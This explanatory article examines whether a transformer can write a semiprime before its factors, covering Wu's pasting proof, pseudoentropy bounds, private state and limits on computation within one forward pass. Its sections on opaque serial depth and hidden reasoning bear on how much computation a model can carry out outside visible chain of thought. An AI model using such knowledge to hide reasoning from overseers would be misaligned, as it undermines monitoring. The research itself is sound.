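# Can a transformer solve a prime-product task without factoring, and what does that show about its hidden computation?

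## What is the prime-product task, and what happens inside a transformer when it answers?

The prime-product task is a small test of how much a language model can compute without writing the steps down. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, from left to right. In this task, it must write two large prime numbers of the same length and their product, which is called a semiprime because it is the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no known method can factor the semiprime, which means recovering the primes from the product alone, once the primes are a few hundred digits long. The order in which the model has to write the three numbers therefore matters greatly.

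Take 617 and 853, which are both prime, and their product 526,301. The task comes in three versions:

- Factors-first: write 617, 853, 526,301. The model picks the primes, and by the time it reaches the product both are in the text, so it only has to multiply.
- Product-first: write 526,301, 617, 853. The model still picks the primes, but it has to write their product before either of them is in the text.
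- Given-number: someone else supplies 526,301, and the model writes 617 and 853. The model had no part in making the number, so a correct answer means that it found the factors.

The product-first order is puzzling. A person with a pencil can pick two primes, multiply them on scrap paper, and then copy out the product followed by the primes, which is no harder than factors-first. A language model that has to answer at once can't write out its working first. Whether it therefore has to factor its own number depends on what information it carries from one written digit to the next.

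### From one token to the next

Models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. Real models often combine several digits into one token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) treats each digit as a separate token, which simplifies the argument without making it less general.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token in the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, attention adds to each position's vector a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones, using weights that the network computes as it runs. This carries information from the beginning of the text to the end. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector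 at the last position into a probability for each token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A separate step, sampling, draws a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text.

In the product-first version, the first pass through this loop yields probabilities for the product's first digit. Suppose the draw gives 5. The second pass starts from the prompt and the 5, and the draw gives 2. Four more draws complete 526,301. So far, the loop has drawn only the product's digits, not the factors 617 and 853. Yet the next pass has to give all its probability to 6 and 8, the first digits of the two factors (or to 6 alone, if the smaller prime must come first).

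On paper nothing has gone wrong. The probability of a whole line is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what stands before it:

P(526,301, 617, 853) = P(526,301) × P(617 | 526,301) × P(853 | 526,301, 617)

The last term needs only a division. The middle term is 1 if the smaller prime comes first, but to know that 617 is the number that deserves it, one has to have factored 526,301. Cao and Vempala use the same contrast to separate statistics from computation. A program that can assemble the whole line before printing it draws random numbers until it has two primes, multiplies them and prints the result, all quickly. A program that must commit to each token in turn has the same distribution to match and, as far as anyone can see, a far more expensive way of matching it. (A short proof by Wu makes this exact.)

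### What the stored activations can hold

The network might store intermediate results in its activations, which are the vectors inside it. While a model writes, the software keeps some of the activations from every earlier position, so that each new pass only has to process the newest token. Perhaps the network computed 617 and 853 while it was writing 526,301, and the saved activations contain them.

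It can't have left a note of a random choice. Attention looks only backwards, so the activations at a position depend on the tokens up to that position, on the network's weights, and on nothing else. Delete the store, run the same text through the network again, and the same activations come back, rounding aside. The store saves recomputation and adds no information. Chance enters only at the sampling step, and its whole outcome is the token that lands in the text. What the model would need for a silent random choice is private state, meaning information carried from one token to the next that nobody could recompute from the prompt and the visible text. ("Visible" here means visible to the model. Reasoning that a company hides from its users still counts, as long as the model can read it back.)

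The store can hold much else, including plans. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that some models represent a word such as "accountant" before they reach it, and that this representation makes them write "an" rather than "a". When the researchers removed the representation, the output changed. This is a real plan held in the activations, but the text and the weights determine it, so a second run over the same text would produce it again.

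*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A user asks a chatbot to pick an option silently, and the chatbot replies that it has. If it had, its probabilities should now be concentrated on one of the three options. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test with numbers, in which a model says that it has thought of a number and the experimenters then ask about the candidates one by one. If the model had committed to a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" would add up to one across the candidates. They generally did not, and models with built-in reasoning such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better. These models are now old, but the argument about stored activations does not depend on how capable a model is.

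Newer models fail in the same way when they host a game of Hangman. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) document this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* for Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. The models can pick a word in their hidden reasoning, but the standard chat interface discards that reasoning after each turn. Agents that keep it can, in principle, retain the word. The paper also gives an impossibility theorem: an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot both leave more than one secret possible and answer consistently with the secret it picked. The proof compares two situations with the same transcript but different secrets, in which the agent must behave identically.

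The theorem is worded more broadly than that proof supports. A host that always picked the same word after the same opening would never face two such situations, so it would answer consistently while the player still had to guess. The proof therefore rules out secrets that can vary while the transcript stays the same, but not secrets, including primes, that the model can work out again from the transcript each time.

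### Serial depth and total work

A forward pass is limited by its memory and by how much computing it can do. The computing can be measured by total work and by serial depth. Total work is the number of elementary operations, whether they run one after another or side by side. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but if you add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, the longest chain is only ten additions. The crudest way to factor 526,301 is to divide it by every prime up to its square root, which is a little over 725. That takes 128 divisions, one for each prime, and none depends on the result of another.

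A forward pass does many operations in parallel and comparatively few in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the steps along the longest path. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they get at most 4,490 steps for the smallest version they analysed and 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum text length. Text length accounts for only 340 of the 11,662 steps, because sums over positions add numbers in pairs, as described above. These counts are upper bounds, since a better arrangement of the same computation might need fewer sequential steps.

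Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count slightly differently and found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. In their data, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Outsiders cannot do this count for closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to some reports, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times within one pass. Looping makes it easier to add depth, though Astra's depth would still have to be within that factor of two.

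Stored activations do not lengthen the chain of sequential steps. A layer's output at an earlier position can feed only into higher layers at later positions, so the longest path still passes through the stack once, however long the text is. Only a written token can carry information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can read back, therefore changes what the model can do. Each token starts a new pass through the layers, so a model that is allowed to write down 617 and 853 first can use them in later steps. Latent reasoning, by contrast, is computation inside the network that never becomes text.

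### How hard is factoring?

The puzzle about the product-first version rests on the assumption that no efficient algorithm on an ordinary (classical) computer factors a noticeable share of random products of two equal-length primes. In computer science, an algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Cao and Vempala set the share at 1%. They assume that for every polynomial-time algorithm there is a length n₀ such that, for primes of n₀ bits or more, the algorithm factors the product of two independent random primes with probability at most 1%.

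Nobody has proved this. The claim is about typical products, which is stronger than saying that some products are hard. It concerns only numbers that are long enough, so it does not apply to 526,301. The evidence is mostly that many people have tried for a long time and failed. RSA, an encryption scheme from 1977 that is still widely used, is safe only as long as outsiders cannot factor its public semiprimes. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition set the current record for the old RSA challenge numbers by factoring one of 260 digits. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, this took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time across many processors and used the general number field sieve, a method that was already standard.

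The sieve's running time lies between polynomial and exponential. Mathematicians measure such times for a number N with the expression L[a, c] = exp(c · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a)), where a = 0 gives polynomial time and a = 1 exponential time in the number's length. The sieve appears to achieve a = 1/3, but the analysis depends on unproved hypotheses, and the best rigorous guarantee since 1992 has been L[1/2, 1]. In November 2026 Google published a claimed proof of L[1/3, 105] by Cogentic, a system of AI agents. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the proof still needs checking and breaks no encryption. Because the constant 105 is so large, the new guarantee is better than the old one only for numbers of more than ten trillion digits, going by the leading terms alone. Even if the proof is right, a = 1/3 is still slower than polynomial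 time, so the assumption stands.

In the same week, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that he had repeatedly heard of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm at OpenAI and Anthropic. If true, the rumour would contradict the assumption that ordinary computers can't factor in polynomial time. He later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, and neither company has published such an algorithm, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026). Even a polynomial-time algorithm could be useless in practice. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of one that needs n¹⁰ operations for an n-bit number. On a 2,048-bit key, a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take about 41 million years.

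The assumption covers only classical computers. Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm in 1994 that factors in polynomial time, but running it against real keys would take a large, stable quantum computer with millions of qubits. In 2023, Tech Monitor's *Have Chinese scientists really cracked RSA encryption with a quantum computer?* put such a machine a decade or more away. Transformers run on classical chips, so the assumption applies to them.

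### Predicting a list of primes

Lines with the product in front can also turn up in the text that models train on. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next, over an enormous body of text. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, observed that the internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives a product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a program that predicts it from left to right has to factor. He concluded that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it did, and that training on human writing therefore does not by itself limit a model to human ability.

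A reply on the same page accepted that some predictions are extremely hard, but objected that we can infer little from this about what a model will learn, because what a system with limited resources ends up doing can differ from what its training objective would reward in the limit. Similarly, people try to predict lottery numbers, but we learn very little about people from how hard that is.

The two sides agree about the primes themselves, since Yudkowsky had written that GPT obviously would not predict such a list for sizable primes. The reply also seems right about the incentive. A predictor that cannot factor does badly on the digits of the first prime and then gets the second by division, so it loses a little accuracy on a very rare kind of text. The list also differs from the product-first version because the number in the training text came from somebody else, so the predictor faces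 the given-number task. A model writing its own line has at least some control over which number it writes.

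## Why is writing the product first as hard as factoring?

In a May 2023 blog post, Gabriel Wu proved that a program which writes the product first, and gives every possible answer its proper probability, could also factor numbers that other people supply. The proof covers any program that writes a string from left to right and chooses each token based on the tokens already written. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a sequential sampler. At each step it can reread the whole text, flip coins and compute for any polynomial amount of time, but it keeps nothing from that step except the new token.

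Wu's target is the uniform distribution over all valid answers. For example, the 143 three-digit primes make 10,296 different products, so the program should write each line (the product, the smaller prime, the larger prime) with probability 1/10,296.

### Random choices are not the obstacle

A sequential sampler discards its random bits after every token, but it can still write a uniformly random prime. Say it has written 6 and needs the second digit of a three-digit prime. It appends two random digits to the 6, redrawing both until the result is prime, say 617. It then writes the 1 and discards the 7. For the last digit it starts again from 61, and may end up with 613. Each digit has the right probability because it is chosen in proportion to the number of primes it can lead to. Even for 300-digit primes, the sampler needs about 700 attempts per digit on average.

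In the factors-first version, the program does this twice and then multiplies. In the product-first version, once the product is in the text, the program would have to keep drawing pairs of primes until it found one whose product is exactly 526,301. About one pair of three-digit primes in 10,000 has that product, so a computer would find one quickly. For 300-digit primes, only about one pair in 10^594 would match, so the search would be infeasible.

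So this particular method fails. Wu's proof rules out every efficient method at once, provided that factoring is hard.

### Pasting in somebody else's number

Suppose that some efficient sequential sampler, call it S, writes exactly the target distribution. Then anyone who wants to factor 526,301 can proceed as follows:

1. Give S its usual prompt, which tells it to choose two primes and write the product first.
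2. Paste 526,301 into the answer, as though S had just written it.
3. Let S continue from there.

S generates each token from only the prompt and the visible text, so it continues from a pasted number just as it would if it had drawn that number itself. Under the target distribution, 526,301 has a positive probability of coming first and every invalid line has probability zero, so S must continue with 617, 853. For numbers of a few hundred digits, S writes at most a few hundred digits, each in polynomial time. The whole procedure is therefore an efficient factoring algorithm, so S cannot exist if no such algorithm does.

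The lack of private state matters at the pasting step. If a program assembles the whole line before printing it, you can't start it in the middle, because a pasted product comes without the stored primes that belong to it. You can only rerun the program until it happens to print your number.

Wu's procedure keeps the prompt the same and changes only the beginning of the answer. If a user instead types "factor 526,301", the model gets a new prompt, and it could fail to factor the number even if it does the product-first task perfectly.

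This first result needs a weaker assumption than the 1% assumption that Cao and Vempala make. An exact sampler would factor every product of two equal-length primes, so we can rule it out if some of these products are hard to factor.

### Why a bigger or deeper transformer does not help

Wu allows the sampler to run loops of any polynomial length and flip coins in the middle of a step, neither of which a transformer can do. Because this broader class of samplers includes transformers, an impossibility result for it also applies to transformers of any polynomial size and depth, including those that run the same layers several times.

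The argument therefore doesn't depend on serial depth. A network with no private state would face the same problem with a million layers as with fifty. The obstruction requires both the lack of private state and too little total work to factor the product. With unlimited time, the sampler could factor the product once it was in the text, so it wouldn't need memory.

Wu's proof turns a single program that works for all lengths into a single factoring algorithm. But a trained network has a fixed size, so handling longer and longer numbers takes a series of larger and larger networks, each with its own weights, and those weights could store useful facts about numbers of a particular length. The proof still works if factoring is hard even for programs with such facts built in. Cryptographers routinely assume this, and Arnon and colleagues use assumptions of this stronger kind throughout. The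 stronger assumption also gives a stronger conclusion, which holds however the weights were found, so better data or a better training method wouldn't help.

### Samplers that only come close

No real model matches a distribution exactly, so an impossibility result for exact samplers doesn't mean much on its own. Wu considers two ways to relax the exactness requirement.

A sampler might never make a mistake but leave out many of the possible products. If you paste in any product that it sometimes writes first, it is certain to continue with the correct factors, because it never writes an invalid line. Pasting therefore factors every product the sampler can write. If efficient algorithms can factor only a vanishing share of all semiprimes, the sampler can write only a vanishing share of them.

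Even a vanishing share of the products can be a great many numbers. There are about 10^594 products of two 300-digit primes, and a billionth of them is 10^585. So the result doesn't rule out a model that writes only products whose factors it can work out, but shows that such a model would miss nearly all the products.

A sampler might also make mistakes. To see how accurate it can be, we number the semiprimes from 1 to N. Let aᵢ be the probability that the sampler writes number i first, and pᵢ the probability that it then continues with the right factors. Let ε be the average of the pᵢ over all N semiprimes, which is the pasting procedure's success rate on a randomly chosen semiprime. If factoring is hard, ε is small.

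The natural measure of closeness is the overlap of the two distributions. For each valid line, take the smaller of the probabilities that the sampler and the target give it, and add these up. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. (One minus the overlap is called the total variation distance.) The target gives each valid line 1/N and the sampler gives it aᵢpᵢ, so

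overlap = Σ min(aᵢpᵢ, 1/N)

The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. Together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives the bound:

overlap ≤ Σ √(aᵢ · pᵢ/N) ≤ √(Σ aᵢ) · √(Σ pᵢ/N) ≤ √ε

The last step uses the fact that the aᵢ add up to at most 1, while the pᵢ/N add up to ε.

Wu proves the same bound by a longer route that also shows the best possible cheat. The sampler can favour easy numbers, but each line adds at most 1/N to the overlap, so writing a number more often than it takes to reach that cap gains nothing. The best plan is to write the easiest number just often enough to reach the cap, then do the same with the next easiest, and so on until the probability runs out. If this fills k lines, the overlap is k/N. Filling line i takes probability 1/(N·pᵢ), where pᵢ is the success rate for that line's number. These probabilities must add up to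 1, which is possible only if the k success rates add up to at least k²/N. All N success rates add up to Nε, so k²/N ≤ Nε and k/N ≤ √ε.

With a success rate of 1%, the overlap is at most 10%, and with 0.01% it is at most 1%. Algebraically, the bound is tight. A sampler would reach it if it wrote only a tenth of all semiprimes, each equally often, and got the factors right a tenth of the time. Its average success over all semiprimes would be 1%, and its overlap with the target would be exactly 10%. A sampler that is always right on 1% of the semiprimes and never writes the others has the same average success but an overlap of only 1%, even though every line it writes is correct.

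This is an odd way to grade a language model, because someone who asks for a semiprime and its factors would much prefer the second sampler, which never gives a wrong answer. Models also have trouble matching a uniform distribution for reasons unrelated to factoring. In 2023 Wu asked GPT-4 sixteen times for a random six-digit number, and six of the answers began with 523, though any given three digits should come up about once in 900 tries. That model is long out of date, but its answers show that a large distance from the uniform distribution is not by itself a sign that a model has run into a hard problem. A model that did come close to the uniform target in this task, however, would have to be able to factor.

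### From 90% to 99%

Cao and Vempala express the same obstruction in ordinary sentences. Each sentence in their "factorization distribution" has the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where p₁ and p₂ are random primes with n/4 digits each, followed by spaces to bring the length to n characters. They conclude from their 1% assumption that, for large enough n, the output of any efficient left-to-right model is at least 0.99 away from this distribution.

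Wu's bound gives only 0.90 from the same assumption, and the short proof in their appendix does not explain the difference. The difference arises because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying. The sampler above gets a tenth of all semiprimes right a tenth of the time. If we give it the same number a hundred times, multiply out each answer and keep one that fits, we almost always succeed for that tenth of the semiprimes. This procedure would factor nearly 10% of all semiprimes, but the assumption allows only 1%, so such a sampler can't exist.

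The same reasoning works for samplers in general. Suppose we try each number 10,000 times. Any number with a success rate of at least 0.1% per try then almost certainly yields its factors, so such numbers make up hardly more than 1% of the total and contribute at most that much to the overlap. The remaining numbers contribute less than 0.1%, however often the sampler writes them, because it almost always gets their factors wrong. The overlap is therefore at most about 1.1%. More tries bring this bound as close to 1% as we like, so the distance of 0.99 holds up to an arbitrarily small margin.

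The appendix seems at odds with the paper's main theorem, which is a positive result about next-token prediction. Cao and Vempala consider recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. They prove that a suitably chosen network with minimal training loss produces text that no small checking program can distinguish from the training text, as long as the program examines only k new tokens at a time. A program that multiplies two primes and compares the result with m is such a checker, which raises the question of whether the theorem guarantees a network that can factor.

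In a sense it does, but the theorem's bound on the network's running time grows faster than exponentially with k, even though the number of nodes grows only polynomially. If k is large enough to cover the factors, that bound allows ample time to try every possible divisor. This doesn't contradict the appendix, which concerns efficient models.

### It is not about primes

Multiplying two primes is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given random output, except with negligible probability. Arnon and colleagues prove a version of Wu's result for every one-way function f. The task is to draw a random n-bit input x and write f(x) followed by x. No polynomial-size sequential sampler without private state can do this, even approximately.

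They measure the error in bits, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over lines drawn from the target, of the base-2 logarithm of the target's probability for the line divided by the sampler's. It is a more natural measure for language models than the overlap because it equals the amount by which the model's average training loss per line exceeds the lowest possible loss.

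The proof again pastes in a number, this time a random f(x), and has the model continue from it. If the continuation is a correct input with probability p, the KL divergence is at least log₂(1/p). For one-way functions, p is eventually smaller than 1/n, so the divergence exceeds log₂ n bits. The same calculation applies to the primes. Once the product is in the text, the correct factors have probability 1 under the target distribution but at most 1% on average under an efficient sampler. A model trained on lines with the product first therefore has an excess loss of at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per line, however long it trains.

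Wu mentions everyday tasks with the same structure, in which a writer makes a choice and reveals it only later. An author of detective stories decides on the culprit before planting the clues, and a Sudoku setter usually starts from the solution. Wu expects left-to-right models to fail at these tasks. The proof doesn't support that, because it relies on the hidden choice being hard to recover. Primes meet this condition because factoring their product is much harder than multiplying them. But an ordinary computer solves a standard Sudoku in a fraction of a second, so a model with enough computation could write the puzzle and then solve it. A model writing a detective story can choose a culprit that follows from the opening chapter and work it out again whenever necessary.

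### When can a program write from left to right?

Wu's proof identifies one kind of text that sequential samplers can't produce. It leaves open which other kinds they can't produce, and whether anything besides one-way functions could be the cause. Arnon and colleagues give a complete answer for samplers without private state, building on work by Vadhan and Zheng (2012) and Agrawal and colleagues (2019).

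The answer uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy doesn't depend on how hard the outcome is to work out. Once 526,301 is in the text, the entropy of the smaller prime is zero, because only 617 is possible. But the digits of a much longer prime would still look uncertain to a program that can't factor the product. Pseudoentropy measures this apparent uncertainty.

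The clearest example of the difference is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has 1,000. The true entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, because only the seed is random. But no efficient program reading the output from left to right can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, so the apparent entropy is 1,000 bits, at least 872 more than the true entropy.

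A sequential sampler that tries to write such outputs can do no better than flip a coin at each position. The result is a string of 1,000 random bits, which is almost never one of the 2^128 strings that the generator can produce, so the sampler's error is as large as the gap.

The general definition likewise replaces the true next token at each position with a substitute that no efficient test that sees the earlier text can tell from the real token. The next-block pseudoentropy is the largest uncertainty that such substitutes can have, added up over all positions. The next-block pseudoentropy gap is this sum minus the true entropy of the whole text. The theorem is that an efficient sequential sampler without private state can come close to a distribution if and only if this gap is small.

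For factors-first lines, the gap is essentially zero, because the digits of the primes really are uncertain and a program that has both primes can compute every digit of the product. For product-first lines, the gap is at least several bits, by the calculation above. Both orders have the same true entropy, so the difference comes entirely from how uncertain each token looks when the program has to write it.

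Wu's argument lacks the "if" half of the theorem, which shows that a suitable sampler exists when the gap is small, so there is no further obstacle to its existence. The sampler may still be hard to find by training, which the theorem doesn't address. This part of the theory is also well established, since its core has been in the literature since 2012 and the new paper mainly makes the numbers explicit.

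The pseudorandom generator is a harder case than the primes in one respect, because reordering its output doesn't help. A program can make the primes easy by writing them first, or by inserting the product in front of them afterwards. The generator's bits look random in whatever fixed order a program writes them, and Arnon and colleagues show that this is true even for samplers with very little private state.

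### Models that compute probabilities

A sequential sampler in this sense only has to draw the next token, but a transformer has to compute the token's probability, which is harder. When the random prime begins with 6, for example, a program can draw the second digit by trying numbers that begin with 6 until it finds a prime. To compute the probability of that digit, it needs the share of all primes beginning with 6 that begin with 60, 61 and so on.

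Wu sketches how a deterministic program could get these shares almost right. It can use the known average density of the primes for the first digits and test each remaining number for the last few digits. No known efficient method gives the shares exactly. Models that compute probabilities are thus a narrower class than sequential samplers, and anything impossible for the samplers is also impossible for them.

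Chu-Cheng Lin and colleagues had already studied this narrower class in 2021, two years before Wu. According to Arnon and colleagues, Lin's group assumed that next-token probabilities are efficient to compute and found limits on what left-to-right models can produce. This assumption holds for transformers, so the earlier work applies to them directly. Wu added a result that doesn't need the assumption, and an example that takes one paragraph to prove. Lance Fortnow has since described the narrower class exactly, as the distributions for which one can efficiently compute the probability that a random text comes before a given text in dictionary order.

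Dictionary order also appears in a result about compression. A compressor turns each text into a string of bits from which a decoder can recover it, and the average length of these strings can't be less than the entropy. Arithmetic coding, a long-established method, turns a good next-token model into a good compressor. It gives short codes to probable texts and long codes to improbable ones, and wastes at most two bits per text. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that the reverse is possible if the compressor is monotone, meaning that whenever one text comes before another in dictionary order, its code does too. The next-token model built from such a compressor has no more excess loss than the compressor has excess length.

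Their construction feeds random bits to the decoder. A text with a ten-bit code comes out on average at least once in 2^10 = 1,024 runs, so texts with short codes are probable, as they should be. The probability that a text begins with 52 is the fraction of random strings that decode to such a text. There are far too many of these strings to count one by one, but the compressor preserves order, so they form a single block. A binary search finds the two ends of the block, and its length gives the probability. The same method gives the probability for 526, and dividing that by the probability for 52 gives the probability that 6 comes after 52.

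Lines with the product first show why binary search needs a compressor that preserves order. The obvious way to shorten "526,301, 617, 853" is to drop the product and keep the primes, since the decoder can multiply them to recover it. This is fast and wastes almost no space, but it scrambles the order. The line for 526,301 comes before the line for 543,293, which is 599 × 907, while the code that starts with 617 comes after the code that starts with 599. The codes for products beginning with 52 are therefore scattered, so binary search doesn't work.

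Mazor and colleagues prove the general point with a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. Each text is the generator's output followed by the seed. A compressor that keeps only the seed is perfect, because its average output length equals the entropy. Yet every efficient next-token model has an excess loss of nearly one bit for each bit of the seed. For the primes, their equivalence means that an efficient compressor that preserves order must waste at least 6.6 bits per line, as a next-token model must.

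They also connect this to pseudoentropy. For texts made of bits, the next-bit pseudoentropy equals the shortest average length that an efficient order-preserving compressor can reach, to within two bits. Such a compressor therefore can't shorten the texts, on average, much below the uncertainty that a left-to-right model can't remove.

All of this depends on one-way functions, whose existence nobody has proved. Mazor and colleagues show that if there were none, any efficient compressor would yield a next-token model that is almost as good, whether or not the compressor preserved order. Impagliazzo and Levin found in 1990 that if every efficient function were easy to invert on typical outputs, every text that a program can produce efficiently could also be produced efficiently from left to right. This would include lines with the product first, because factoring would be easy.

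## Can a model write a semiprime and its factors without factoring, if it chooses the number?

A model can write a semiprime and its factors without factoring, but only for a small share of the numbers it might have written. Wu's proof doesn't rule out a model that writes only products whose factors it can work out again. For example, the first digits of the product could determine which primes go into it.

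### The first digits pick the primes

The example below is an illustration, not a reported experiment. Suppose that a model's weights contain a fixed rule that turns any two leading digits into a three-digit prime, and that the rule turns 52 into 617. The model can then write a product-first line as follows:

1. It draws the digits 5 and 2. These are its only random choices.
2. It applies the rule to 52 and gets 617. It then looks for the smallest prime q for which 617 × q is a six-digit number starting with 52. Any q from 843 to 858 gives such a number, and the smallest prime among them is 853.
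3. It multiplies 617 by 853, gets 526,301 and writes the third digit, 6.
4. For the next digit it does the whole calculation again, which it can do because the 52 is still in the text. In this way it writes 3, then 0, then 1.
5. With the product complete, it applies the rule to 52 once more and writes 617 and 853.

The model never uses the digits 6301 to find the primes, so it hasn't factored anything. It also needs no private state, because its only random choice is visible at the start of the line.

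The same model fails when it is given 528,007, which is 619 × 853. This number also starts with 52, so the rule returns 617 again, but dividing 528,007 by 617 leaves a remainder of 472.

There are only 90 pairs of leading digits, so the model can write at most 90 different products. About 8,000 products of two three-digit primes have six digits, so the model covers roughly 1% of them. This agrees with Wu's result for samplers that never make a mistake, since pasting works only for those 90 products.

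### How many digits can the model choose freely?

The model could cover more products if the rule started from more digits. Three leading digits would allow up to 900 products, but the rule would need more carefully chosen primes. With 617 as one factor, only one or two values of q give a product that starts with three particular digits, and usually none of them is prime.

People who generate RSA keys have studied the same problem as a way to save storage. If half the digits of a public semiprime can encode the owner's name or account number, nobody has to store that information separately. *Generating RSA Moduli with a Predetermined Portion* (Lenstra, 1998) reviewed and generalised a method for this. A mailing-list thread, *RFC*, lists a 1995 article on the idea by Vanstone and Zuccherato, and a reply points to a still earlier paper.

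Lenstra's patent, *Generating RSA moduli including a predetermined portion*, describes a method that starts with a random prime p of half the desired length. The method writes the prescribed digits followed by filler, rounds this number up to the next multiple of p, and divides by p to get q. If q isn't prime, it adds one to q and tests again. Each increment adds p to the product, which normally changes only the lower half of its digits. If the prescribed digits change before q is prime, the method starts again with another p.

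The method can therefore prescribe almost half of the digits. For a 1,024-bit number, the patent allows about 505 leading bits to be prescribed. It leaves a few bits free because only about one in 355 numbers of q's size is prime. According to Lenstra's 1998 paper, the method is as efficient as ordinary key generation, and the resulting numbers don't seem less secure.

Lenstra picks p at random, so the prescribed digits don't reveal it. A language model would instead have to compute p from those digits by a fixed rule, so that it could find p again later. Anyone who knew the rule could do the same, which would make the number useless as an RSA key.

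With 300-digit primes, the model could draw about 298 of the product's 600 digits at random and compute the rest. It could then write about 10^298 different lines, but there are about 10^594 products, so it could produce only about one in 10^296 of them. *Method for calculating compressed RSA moduli* (Diehl and Joye, 2009) describes a method that fixes up to two thirds of the bits. With this method, the model could write about 10^400 lines, or one product in 10^194.

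Any such method works if the model replaces the method's random choices with a rule that gives the same result on a second run. The more digits the method can prescribe, the more products the model can write, but a method that could prescribe every digit would be a factoring algorithm.

Nobody would notice the missing products by reading the output, because even 10^298 lines are far too many for one to turn up twice. If one-way functions exist, the rule can also scramble the leading digits so that its choices look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule. No efficient test could then distinguish the finished lines from lines with independently drawn primes, even though the two distributions hardly overlap. To detect that the model relies on choosing the number, one would have to give it a number someone else chose.

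All of this assumes that the model can find and multiply large primes within each forward pass, which a network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to do.

### A memorised list, a seed or random activations

In the simplest version of the rule, the model memorises a list of semiprimes with their factors, picks one, and then looks up its factors. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most about eight billion pairs of 300-digit primes. A rule that computes its primes instead of storing them covers far more products.

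A random seed in the prompt solves the coverage problem. Wu suggests putting the seed at the start of a session, where the model can read it but the user can't. The model then computes both primes from the seed by a fixed rule each time it needs them. A seed of about 2,000 bits is long enough to allow every pair of 300-digit primes.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the model reads the seed before it reaches the product and can compute the factors from the seed. The pasting trick also fails. If the seed leads to 617 and 853 and somebody pastes in 528,007, the model still writes 617 and 853.

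In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) offer some indirect evidence on whether a trained network can apply a scrambling rule of this kind. They trained small transformers on the output of a common family of random-number generators. At every step, each generator updates a hidden number by multiplying it by a constant a, adding a constant c, and taking the remainder modulo m. It then mixes up the bits and outputs only some of them. The transformers had to predict the next output for values of a and c that were not used in training.

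They succeeded for m up to 2^22. A network with only four layers got more than 90% of its predictions right once it had seen about √m/2 outputs, which is 128 for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. For m of 2^20 or more, training succeeded within the fixed budget only if the network had first learned a smaller case.

Inferring an unknown rule from its output is harder than applying a known rule to a visible seed, so the result is encouraging. But a 22-bit hidden number is far smaller than a 1,000-bit prime. These generators also have regularities that a network can exploit, which cryptographic generators are designed to avoid. Nor would 90% accuracy be enough, since a single wrong digit makes a factor wrong.

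Wu also suggests making the activations themselves random. If a layer added noise while the model wrote the first digit, later positions could look up the result in the stored activations. This would be real private state, because a second run over the same text would give different primes.

### A few bits of private state

Arnon and colleagues prove that a stateless sampler can imitate one with k bits of private state as closely as desired, using a program about 2^k times as large, with further factors polynomial in the length of the text, the size of the alphabet and the accuracy. Ten private bits therefore save a factor of about a thousand, which matters little when the question is whether a task takes polynomial time.

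To see how the imitation works, take a sampler that privately picks a pair of three-digit primes before it writes anything. There are 10,296 such pairs, so 14 bits are enough to remember which one it picked. The stateless sampler doesn't know the pair, but it can estimate which pairs are still possible:

1. It simulates the start of the other sampler many times and keeps the pairs whose product begins with 5, the digit that is actually in the text.
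2. It draws new pairs from those it kept, and keeps the ones whose second digit is 2.
3. It continues through all the digits written so far, then draws one of the remaining pairs and writes the next digit of its product.

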